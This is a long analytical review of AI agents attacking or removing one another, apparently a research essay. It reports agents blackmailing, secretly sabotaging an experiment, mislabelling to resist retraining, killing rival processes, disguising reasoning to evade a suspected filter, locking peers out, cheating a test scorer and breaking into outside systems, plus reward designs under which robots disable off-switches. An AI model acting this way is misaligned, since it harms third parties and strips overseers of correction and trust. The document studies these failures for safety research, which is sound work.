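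*Good Models, Bad Choices* concludes, more reassuringly, that a skilled team had to work hard to produce behaviour that hadn't appeared in ordinary use. Salib answers that the prompts pushed models less than earlier tests had, because they lacked any statement that only the goal mattered, and that models misbehaved at high rates even without an explicit goal. He also expects real agents to have few options fairly often.

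These positions are compatible, because the tests measure what a model does when it has a deadline, a damaging secret and no other way out, not how often that happens. If it happened in one deployment in a million, a blackmail rate of 96% would mean about one case of blackmail per million deployments. Agents with wider access to email and company systems will probably face such situations more often.

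### What newer models do

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a small test of four newer models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast) in the blackmail scenario and in another where a model can leak company secrets. None of the 48 runs ended in a harmful act. The paper suggests that developers' training now covers these well-known scenarios, so a good result may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

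The rerun has other weaknesses. Each model had only six blackmail runs. At least half of all blackmail runs hit a length limit before the model gave its decision, although its reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail. The rerun also left out the server-room scenario.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, partly through the training described later. They looked for new kinds of failure instead, and found models that sabotaged research, helped a user hide fraud, falsified labels and coached an employee to leak information. None of these involved removing a person, but some left the people in charge with less control.

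In the sabotage scenario, a research agent has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader has overruled it and restricted where it can post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other 11 models interfered secretly in one of 220 runs. Many of these models blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

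In the labelling tests, each model acted as an overseer and judged whether another model had followed its operator's instructions, in transcripts where the other model had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6% of the time when told that the right answer would help train such refusals out of future models. Its error rate fell to 16.7% when it was told that the wrong answer would do so. People who relied on these labels would lose some of their ability to correct later models, even though nobody had interfered with their controls.

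Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until particular models misbehaved, so the results can't be used to rank models by safety. Most of the rates also come from 20 runs per model, which is enough to show that a failure recurs but not to estimate its rate precisely.

### Wording, role-play and recognising a test

A language model gets its goal from the prompt, so its behavior should depend somewhat on the prompt's wording. Rehm tested this by adding short notes to the ballot on an exile law. A note telling agents to act in their own interest raised approval for exiling another agent by 13 percentage points. A note saying that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered it by 28 points, while one saying that the exiled agent would die lowered it by only 10.

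These notes changed the agent's goal, the rules or the stakes, and it would be worrying if they never affected its vote. Responses to other changes in wording are harder to defend. Calling Sugarscape a game or leaving a victim's name out of a preview doesn't change what an agent gains by attacking. When such details change a model's behaviour, an attack rate measured with one prompt is a poor estimate of what the model would do with another, even if researchers run the first prompt many times.

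Role-play is a plausible explanation for these results. Stories about starving rivals or an executive with a secret tend to end in violence or blackmail, and a model trained on such stories may continue the scenario the same way. If so, the results would be a weaker guide to ordinary settings, such as a backup job that another program keeps interrupting. The behaviour would still be unsafe, because a model that controls real email can send a real threat while role-playing.

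Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real. This is only a correlation, since whatever made it believe the story might also have made it more likely to blackmail. Lynch and colleagues report stronger evidence from an experiment on a model's internals. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so at least some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

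Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. There are too few runs to show a difference in either direction, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

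## Agents sharing real computers: laboratory tests and incidents

In most of the games and simulations, agents could attack each other because a designer had given them a beam, an exile vote or a report button. A real computer already has functions that agents could use against each other. An agent that can type commands can often end a *process* (a running program), and an agent with administrator rights can close other users' accounts. People, and often coding agents, need these powers for ordinary maintenance.

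### An accident in a shared workspace

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, reviews how the model behaved while Anthropic was using and evaluating it internally. An automated system monitored most of this activity and flagged misbehaviour.

In one case, Mythos 5 agents were supposed to solve maths problems independently, but some accidentally started up in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many of these agents killed the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being killed themselves. Some gave their processes misleading names, launched decoys or left a program running in the background to kill duplicates.

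Some agents also mistakenly thought that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for certain keywords and killing their processes when it found one, so they decided to disguise their vocabulary. Rewording reasoning to get past a filter is an attempt to evade oversight, even when the agent is wrong about the filter. A conflict over shared resources had led to behaviour that could make the agents harder to monitor.

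Anthropic classed the episode as a "multiagent turf war" and called such events "very rare", having observed one instance. It found Mythos 5 getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), and described agents killing each other's processes as even rarer.

Those rates are low partly because most agents never share a workspace by accident. If one completion in 100,000 came from agents that did, those agents could fight every time and the rate would still be only 0.001%. Anthropic doesn't report how many accidentally shared workspaces had no fights, so we can't judge how readily Mythos 5 fights in that situation.

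The agents did have something to gain. If four agents share a limit of 100 requests a minute, each gets 25 on average, and one that removes the other three gets all 100. Agents can also crowd each other out without removing one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

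Some of the maths agents may not have known that they had rivals. An agent that found an unexplained copy of its own program using up its requests could have mistaken the copy for a process left over from a crash and killed it as routine cleanup. The decoys and misleading names are harder to explain this way, since an agent has no reason to hide from a leftover process.

Anthropic recorded the accident again in its August 2026 risk report. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Axios attributes the change to a series of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a forum post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic thinks the models are trying to do the task well in the cases of misbehaviour it knows about, and considers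 those cases concerning but not catastrophic.

This is reassuring if the worry is that models have secret aims, but less so about removal, because the removal inequality describes an agent that wants only to finish its task. Anthropic calls this sort of behaviour "overeagerness". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* explains that the term covers things like deleting files or crossing security boundaries to succeed at a difficult task, and speculates that models have a fairly general tendency to seek the *appearance* of success.

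### Three agents and one program

Anthropic has also run a controlled experiment, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. In each run, three copies of one Claude model were told to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 groups for each model and watched each group for four hours.

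Fights broke out among the agents with every model. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging the others' work while protecting their own. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
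|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take any further part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Unsettled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

When the other agents are passive, the most stubborn one ends up in control, even though the result can look peaceful. Similarly, in the hawk–dove experiment, one agent learned to go straight while the other gave way.

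Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 settled within two hours. Each model had 120 runs, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although all the runs used the same kind of task.

The task made truces hard to reach because the three instructions were incompatible. If the agents keep replacing each other's versions until time runs out, each has about a one-in-three chance that its own version will be in place at the end. Asking a person to choose gives an agent about the same chance, while locking out the other two raises it to nearly 100%. An agent that cared only about carrying out its own instruction would therefore lock the others out. The maths agents had an easier situation, since they could all have solved their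 problems if they had accepted working more slowly.

Some agents were tempted to use force even though they recognized what was wrong with it. A Mythos Preview agent noted that it could take away the other agents' access and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then wondered whether the alternative was an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

The successful truces usually began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then left each other notes of apology, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote "I behaved badly" and thought that its peers had acted with integrity.

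The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and made peace. This is much better than a permanent lockout, but an agent that has already won can largely dictate the terms. On a real company's system, even a short lockout could also interrupt unrelated work.

Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. It suspects that the two older models did badly because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. An agent that can't work out why its changes keep disappearing has few options besides attacking its rivals again.

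In the accident, Mythos 5 agents fought over maths problems that all of them could have solved, yet they made peace over a program that only one of them could control. This may be because the agents rewriting the program had four hours to discover each other and could leave messages where the others would find them. At least some of the maths agents blamed a filter and didn't know there were opponents to negotiate with.

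All three agents in each run were also copies of the same model. Anthropic found that copies tend to act alike. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of work exactly the same name. This similarity could make a truce easier, because a proposal that seems fair to one copy will probably seem fair to the others, but it can also make one harder. When Claude agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. We therefore can't infer from Mythos 5's truce rate how it would get on with agents from another company.

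### The contest for ownership

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest. They built versions of the program in their own languages, compared how well each version performed, and agreed that the winner would own the program.

The agent using Rust had reasoned beforehand that "Rust likely wins such a bake-off" and that proposing one was "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up on what their users had asked for.

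This is a clear improvement on sabotage. The losing agents also kept the agreement with nobody to enforce it, which game theory suggests should be difficult.

The agents had no authority to award the program to the winner of a speed test. A user might have asked for Go because everyone on the team knows Go and nobody knows Rust. A speed test is irrelevant to that reason, and the user might gladly accept a slower program. The agents could have stopped and asked the people who had given them conflicting instructions, as agents did in many of the other truces. Instead, they settled the users' disagreement by bargaining with each other, and the agent that proposed the test had an advantage.

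Anthropic sees a broader trade-off here between the benefits of agents acting independently and people's ability to correct them. An agent that never gives up its instructions will fight anyone who gets in the way, but if it gives them up whenever its peers agree, its user no longer controls it. An agent that can bargain away the choice of programming language might also bargain away an instruction not to touch customer data. A truce is therefore much better for the user when it leads the agents to ask a person what to do than when it leaves one agent the winner, although both outcomes count towards the 98%.

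### A stranger on a waiting list

Agents can settle a conflict only if both sides know it exists. In Australia, an AI assistant cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waiting list. The stranger had done nothing to the assistant and had no chance to object or offer a deal.

Each person on a waiting list delays everyone behind them, so an assistant trying to get its user a place can gain by removing anyone ahead of the user. It has little to lose if the removed person never finds out why their place disappeared. By default, the removal inequality doesn't include that person's loss.

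One case can't establish that an assistant acted for this reason, because it could have cancelled the wrong booking by mistake. It would help to know whether the assistant realised that the place belonged to somebody else. A better test would be whether the same assistant ever cancels places behind its user, which would be just as easy to do by mistake but wouldn't benefit the user.

Whatever the motive, the booking system must have allowed the cancellation. If the system required a person's permission before their place could be cancelled, it would protect strangers from every assistant, including those whose objectives nobody has checked.

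### Agents that gave up their own chances

Agents sharing a computer don't always attack each other. The evaluation organisation METR investigated a case from July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a particular program using a particular weakness, but many of these tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

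METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the group tried to find a way of cheating that would work for everyone. Some of its experiments required an agent to risk its own task:

- One agent volunteered to try to force its own machine to restart, so that the others could learn what would happen. It never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.
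- Several agents tried to shut down the program they were supposed to break into, hoping that an easier version would replace it. A coordinator told one of them to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".
- Others left something behind that would send the group information about the scoring after they had finished, when they could no longer benefit from it.

These agents often thought they had little to lose, because many had seen an answer the group had worked out illegitimately and believed the scoring system would disqualify them for it. One agent had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run early. After others urged it to, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

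Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that volunteering for an experiment would end this chance but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain 2 in total. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse, but one that values another agent's success at more than 1% of its own should volunteer.

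The agents were wrong about the scoring, however. METR found that OpenAI wasn't checking how they had obtained their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Under the actual scoring, the volunteer in the example would be giving up an almost certain pass, which would make sense only if it valued another agent's success about half as much as its own. The agents didn't know they were giving this up, so they were less generous than they appear.

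The agents could also be careful when they thought they had more to lose. The agent that first suggested gathering information about the scoring prepared an ambitious version of the experiment for its own run, but deleted it minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its task.

Other agents decided less freely, because recruiters looked for those that were running out of budget and pressed them to take part. One agent promised to try an experiment and then wanted to wait two hours. A second agent told it to keep its commitment, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the information would help hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" what remained of its budget, but apparently went ahead.

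METR noticed no *free-riding*, in which an agent uses the group's discoveries while working only for itself. The tasks help explain this, since one agent's success didn't lower another's score, and a method of cheating that worked for one would probably work for many. An agent would have gained almost nothing by removing another, and would have lost a source of help. The marketing agents that filed false reports against their rivals, by contrast, were competing for the same votes.

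The group still had conflicts. When one agent found that something it relied on had changed, it suspected that someone "reckless or malign" was responsible and rushed to change it back. This is close to how the turf wars began. But the agents had developed customs for such situations, including requests to hold off, vetoes and a named owner for each shared resource. In one case, a file was missing and its owner had stopped responding. Another agent looked up how the group had handled this before, announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent for taking over.

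That takeover displaced an agent without conflict because the owner had a chance to object and could return. The custom of allowing time for objections gave less protection when agents were in a hurry. Another agent waited only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a riskier plan.

Agents that sacrifice themselves for each other are not necessarily safe for people. These agents treated each other well while working together to deceive a scoring system and break into another company's computers. They saw the test's scoring, the main obstacle to their goal, as a kind of overseer and worked hard against it. An agent that is loyal to its peers may also be less likely to report them.

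METR's examples are also less certain than a count from a controlled experiment. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied heavily on AI agents to find and summarise the interesting parts. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have described the behaviour too charitably. The examples show that some agents took such risks for the group, but not how many refused the same request.

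### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest explanation for the turf wars is that the agents were pursuing their goals, and stopping another agent that was using up resources or undoing work helped with the task. Alternatively, the agents may have mistaken ordinary interference for hostility and fought back. Training may also have given them habits, such as treating every obstacle as something to defeat, that they followed even when this didn't help.

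More than one of these can be true at once. In the preemption model, an agent that expects an attack may do better by striking first, so a mistaken belief about a rival can turn an attack into sensible goal pursuit. Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | Give each agent its own files and request limit, but leave the others within reach | Attacks almost stop |
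| Mistaken hostility | Keep the interference, but explain that it comes from colleagues with conflicting instructions | Attacks fall sharply |
| Habits from training | Keep the situation the same, but compare models with and without the suspected training | Attacks depend on the training |

In the test for mistaken hostility, telling agents about their colleagues might reduce attacks because the agents then know there is someone to negotiate with, rather than because it clears up a misunderstanding. A fairer comparison would tell both groups that other agents are present and stop them all from communicating, but explain the conflicting instructions to only one group.

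The migration experiment gives some support to the idea that agents act out of mistaken hostility, since they assumed the worst at first and often made peace once they understood the conflict. But the Mythos Preview agent that considered a lockout already thought of the others as colleagues, so understanding the situation correctly doesn't remove the temptation to lock others out. Hostility also doesn't explain the gym case well, because the stranger hadn't interfered with anything.

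Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, provides more direct evidence that training can make a model more aggressive. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in the competition. Anthropic blamed business-specific training and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left these out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is the kind of comparison that the last row of the table calls for, although it can't show which of the two kinds of training was responsible. Threatening a competitor in a business game is also quite different from killing its processes.

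Training may also explain the self-sacrifice. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work as assistants to a coordinating agent. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociology researcher Or Rubin suggests three causes but stresses that they are hypotheses. The agents may have given in to pressure because training had made them agreeable, they may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or training may have rewarded them for a group's success.

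A small change to the setup could also show why agents volunteer. If they volunteer because they are agreeable, they should do it much less often when nobody asks, even if they know that the experiment would help. If they value the group's success, the number of agents who would benefit should matter more than how hard a recruiter presses. Comparing Claude's turf wars with the self-sacrifice of OpenAI's agents can't show which explanation is right, because the two cases differ in the models, the tasks and what each agent stood to gain.

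The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence but isn't enough on its own, because some of the maths agents gave a wrong explanation for why their processes were killed. Researchers could test whether such a belief affected what an agent did by editing the record of a run. For the workspace accident, they could stop a transcript just before an agent's first attack, add a correct explanation of the shared folder, and let the model continue many times. If it still killed the other agents about as often as it did without the explanation, confusion about who those agents were would not be the main cause.

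## Training experiments: rewards that count what happens to other agents

Designers can also try to prevent removal by changing the objective, so that an agent loses points when others lose something. The robot in the 100-step example gained 25 jobs by disabling its neighbour, and its objective ignored whatever the neighbour lost. Suppose the neighbour loses 60 jobs. If the objective counts each of those jobs with a weight of w, removal pays only when

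25 > 60w.

Any weight above 25/60, or about 0.42, therefore protects the neighbour. The robot can still value its own work at more than twice its neighbour's.

A weight that works in one situation can fail in another. Over 200 steps, the robot gains 55 jobs by disabling its neighbour and the neighbour loses 120, so the threshold rises to about 0.46. A robot with a weight of 0.44 would spare its neighbour on the short task and disable it on the long one. If the neighbour did little work and stood to lose only 20 jobs over 100 steps, the weight would have to be above 1.25 to protect it.

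The calculation also assumes that the robot knows its neighbour's goal. Researchers have tried objectives that need less information, mostly in small gridworlds between 2018 and 2021. More recent work has refined the formulas and begun to apply them to language models.

### Charging an agent for side effects

A *side-effect penalty* charges an agent for changes that its task didn't call for. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a version called *attainable utility preservation*, which needs no list of things to leave alone. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them:

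penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|.

Qᵢ is the discounted total that the agent could still collect if it switched to auxiliary goal i. The agent maximises

task reward − λ × penalty / scale,

where λ sets how cautious it is and the scale is the total it could collect on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer do well at any goal that needs the vase intact, so it pays a penalty even though nobody mentioned vases. As few as five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

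Two of the five test gridworlds involve removal. In one, a human paces across the shortest route to the goal, and bumping into the human removes them. In the other, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch on its way. An ordinary agent removed the human and disabled the switch. An agent with the penalty, planning nine steps ahead, walked around the human. It also let itself be shut down, although this meant never reaching its goal.

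Penalizing an agent for becoming more able to do things can discourage it from disabling an operator's controls. Suppose an operator is about to lock two of three rooms, and there is one auxiliary goal for reaching each room, worth 1 point. If the robot does nothing, it can score 1, 0 and 0 on the three goals. If it disables the operator's lock, it can score 1 on each. A penalty for every change is then 2, while a penalty for losses alone is 0 because none of the scores fell. When Turner and colleagues tested a version that penalized only losses, the agent still avoided the human but disabled its off-switch.

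Even the full penalty can miss a removal if the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose the auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference between these values, 1 point, even though staying on is worth about 250 points more than being shut down. Planning several steps ahead fixed this because the comparison then included the shutdown.

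That fix works because the agent's chance to disable the switch soon passes. If a robot can lock out a rival at any time, it already has nearly all the options that a lockout would give it, and waiting delays it by only a few steps. If it can also reverse the lockout, it loses almost nothing on goals that need the rival. The formula would then penalize the lockout very little, however much the rival suffered. Destroying the rival would bring a larger penalty because some random goals are better served with the rival still there, which is much the same reason the formula penalizes breaking a vase.

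The penalty also discourages useful intervention. In another test, a pallet is moving towards a human, and the correct behaviour is to let the pallet continue, because workers may be expecting the delivery. An agent that has learned not to interfere with such processes might also fail to stop a runaway pallet from injuring someone.

Later methods differ in which changes they penalise. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only negative changes. This avoids discouraging improvements, but the failure seen in the off-switch test remains possible unless another part of the objective prevents it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still penalises every change. It adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, as measured by a scoring function the designer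 supplies.

Penalties can also reduce harm among language model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), one team's agent asks another team's agent for a favour that may damage the work of an absent third team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about which change had broken something downstream seemed to let agents keep helping in safer ways.

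### Counting other agents' scores

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other agents' rewards directly into the objective. When two agents act at the same time, the caring agent maximises

own reward + w × the other agent's expected reward.

The researchers tested this in a gridworld where two agents must each make a box in a factory. The agents share one key, and an agent that leaves with it locks the other out for good. One of the agents follows a fixed policy.

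| Weight on the other agent | What the caring agent does | Its score | The other's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

These thresholds come from the same calculation as the robot's 0.42. By returning the key, the caring agent loses 1 point and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so a weight above 1/90 is enough. By letting the other agent go first, it loses 8 points and spares the other agent a loss of 8, so the weight must be above 1. A very small weight can therefore prevent a lockout that brings the agent almost no benefit, but it would not protect the neighbour in the 100-step example.

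Giving more weight to what happens to other agents isn't always better. In a version where the agents take turns, an agent that gives this a lot of weight loses 12 points by carrying extra materials to the factory for the next agent, which could have fetched them itself while losing the same number of points or fewer.

The caring agent can use a probability distribution over what others might value, so it doesn't need to know exactly who else is around. The designer can choose how to combine the others' interests. In one example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for the others. If it counts their average reward, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it counts only the worst-off agent, it places the doll to shorten the longest walk any of them has to make. If it counts losses but not gains, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make things worse for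 one of them.

Another example shows how concern for one agent can restrict another. Three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden belonging to agent 2, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. Agent 1 values agent 3's points as much as its own. If it gives agent 2's points no weight, it walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence that forces agent 3 to go around too. Keeping agent 3 out is worth 10 × 20 = 200 points to agent 1, far more than it loses from the fence and agent 3's longer walk. Agent 3 is therefore worse off when agent 1 gives agent 2's points a weight of 10 than when it gives them a weight of 1.

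A weight also means little unless the agents' scores are on comparable scales. If the neighbour's designer awarded 10 points per job, the robot's removal would cost it 600 points, and a weight of 0.05 would protect it. At a tenth of a point per job, the weight would have to be above 4. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't solve it. They also warn that someone could set the weights so that the agent gains when others lose. (Some of these formulas count the effect on others only when the agent finishes, so an agent that has caused harm may have a reason never to finish.)

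Adding up scores can also hide a serious harm to one party behind gains to others. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead subtracts a multiple of the *harm rate*, which measures harm relative to a reference action. Its examples are medical, such as surgery that leaves some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would have. If the penalty were applied to removing other agents, its size would depend heavily on the reference action, since locking a rival out looks harmful when the reference is leaving the rival alone but not when the reference is destroying it.

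### Giving others more choice

Finding out what another agent values is often difficult. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoid this problem by applying the instrumental convergence argument to helping others. If having more options helps with most goals, a helper can probably benefit another agent by giving it more options, whatever its goal.

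The helper is rewarded only for how much choice another agent, the leader, has. The simplest measure is the number of different states the leader could reach within n steps. A second measure also accounts for how likely the leader is to reach each state, and a third covers only how varied the leader's next action is.

In one gridworld, the leader can get an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that opens a door. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch without a reward for the apple. In a game where two agents must stand on either side of an apple to collect it, a helper rewarded for giving the leader more choice did about as well as one rewarded for the apples.

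But a helper rewarded for the leader's freedom can also block the leader from what it wants. In another layout, the leader can reach the apple at the end of a corridor without help. A helper that counted only the leader's immediate options, but gave a lot of weight to the future, blocked the entrance. A corridor offers fewer moves than an open room, so the leader scored higher on the measure by staying out, even though it wanted the apple. Helpers with a longer horizon stayed out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues present this as a failure that the right settings can prevent, but a designer would have to know those settings before seeing the failure.

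The helpers' reward also counts only the leader's freedom. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to protect the leader from pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers were rewarded for the leader's own score. Defending the leader from an attack is reasonable, but because the reward ignored the pursuers' freedom, the helpers would have had the same reason to obstruct pursuers who were trying to deliver a warning.

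An assistant that increases one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. It defines empowerment as how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If a person has four buttons that open four different doors and presses each equally often, their empowerment is 2 bits. If somebody rewires the buttons so that they all open the same door, it falls to 0, even though the person can still press all four.

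In one experiment, an assistant moved boxes around a gridworld that its user shared with a bystander. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and changing the assistant's objective made a large difference even in the same layout.

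The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective, which again raises the question of how much weight to give it. Someone also has to decide who counts as a bystander. For example, *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their objective doesn't mention.

### Human power as the whole objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and give the robot no task except to increase people's power and share it out fairly. For each person, they calculate

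X = sum over possible goals of (chance of achieving the goal)².

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2. Someone who can choose only between two coin flips, with four different possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as someone with a single certain outcome. A person's power is the base-2 logarithm of X, so each doubling of their reliable options adds one bit.

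The preferred version adds up 1/X for everyone, and the robot tries to keep this total low now and in the future. The total rises sharply when somebody has very few options. If two people have two options each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot leaves one person with only one option and gives the other a million, the total is slightly above 1, so the robot does better to leave them both with two.

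This protection weakens as more people benefit. With three people who have two options each, the total is 1.5. The robot would favour taking away one person's choice to give the other two practically unlimited options, because that would lower the total to about 1. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) let designers strengthen the protection by raising 1/X to a power ξ. The robot would then not favour taking away one person's last choice for any gain to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with the same two options. Protecting that choice against gains to a million people would require a ξ of about 20.

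In a small gridworld, the robot learned to fetch a key, open a door and move aside so that a human could get through. It did this in all five training runs, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This is encouraging, but the test had only one human, so it involved no conflict between people.

The robot may also disable some of its overseer's controls. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because a person who destroyed it would permanently lose its help. It may disable the pause button as well if it expects people to press the buttons often or estimates that its help is very valuable.

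They suggest that this may not be a bad thing, since the robot refuses only when, by its own measure, refusing increases human power. That is reassuring only if the measure and the robot's model of the world are right. A faulty robot that overestimated how much it helped people would have an even stronger reason to disable the button.

An agent could also raise people's measured power without benefiting them. The formula counts every goal equally, so a robot that replaced four important options with 100 trivial ones would raise someone's power from 2 bits to about 6.6, although the formula does discourage offering so many options that people start making mistakes. The robot might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a conveniently inaccurate model of the world, and they call for independent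 attempts to break the approach. Their robot chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one, partly to limit the damage from errors in the measure.

The choice of whom to count matters even more here than in the garden example. If one of the three people with two options each dies and the robot still counts them as a person with no choice, the total rises from 1.5 to 2, so the death counts as a loss. If the robot leaves the dead out of the calculation, the total falls to 1, and the death counts as an improvement. The published model avoids this problem by keeping the list of people fixed, but a robot working over many years would need a rule for births and deaths. Other AI agents aren't on the list, so disabling one would lower the robot's score only if some person lost power as a result.

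### Envy, guilt and altruism

Economists have long used formulas for *inequity aversion*, a dislike of unequal outcomes, to explain why people give money away or pay to punish cheats. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted one for reinforcement learning. With two agents, it is

own reward − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the other is behind).

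In larger groups, the agent averages these gaps over all the others. The weight α is often described as envy and β as guilt.

The guilt term can remove the robot's incentive to disable its neighbour. Suppose the robot completes 70 jobs and the neighbour 60 if both keep working, but the robot completes 95 and the neighbour none if the robot disables it. Disabling the neighbour gains the robot 25 jobs but widens its lead by 85, from 10 to 95, so it lowers the robot's score when β is above 25/85, or about 0.29. The envy term can strengthen the incentive. If the neighbour were completing 90 jobs and α were 5, the robot's score with both working would be 70 − 5 × 20 = −30. Ignoring guilt, disabling the neighbour would raise the score to 95, a gain of 125, compared with 25 without envy.

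In an experiment with two separate rooms, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed any apples the richer one hadn't eaten, but got nothing for doing so. Selfish agents left the button alone, but envious agents attacked by pressing it because of their concern for fairness.

The same motive was useful in Harvest, a version of the commons game in which the beam takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that fires it, but doesn't remove anyone. One envious agent among five was enough to make the apples last, because it fined the agents that were eating too many. But the fines were so large that they cancelled much of the group's gain.

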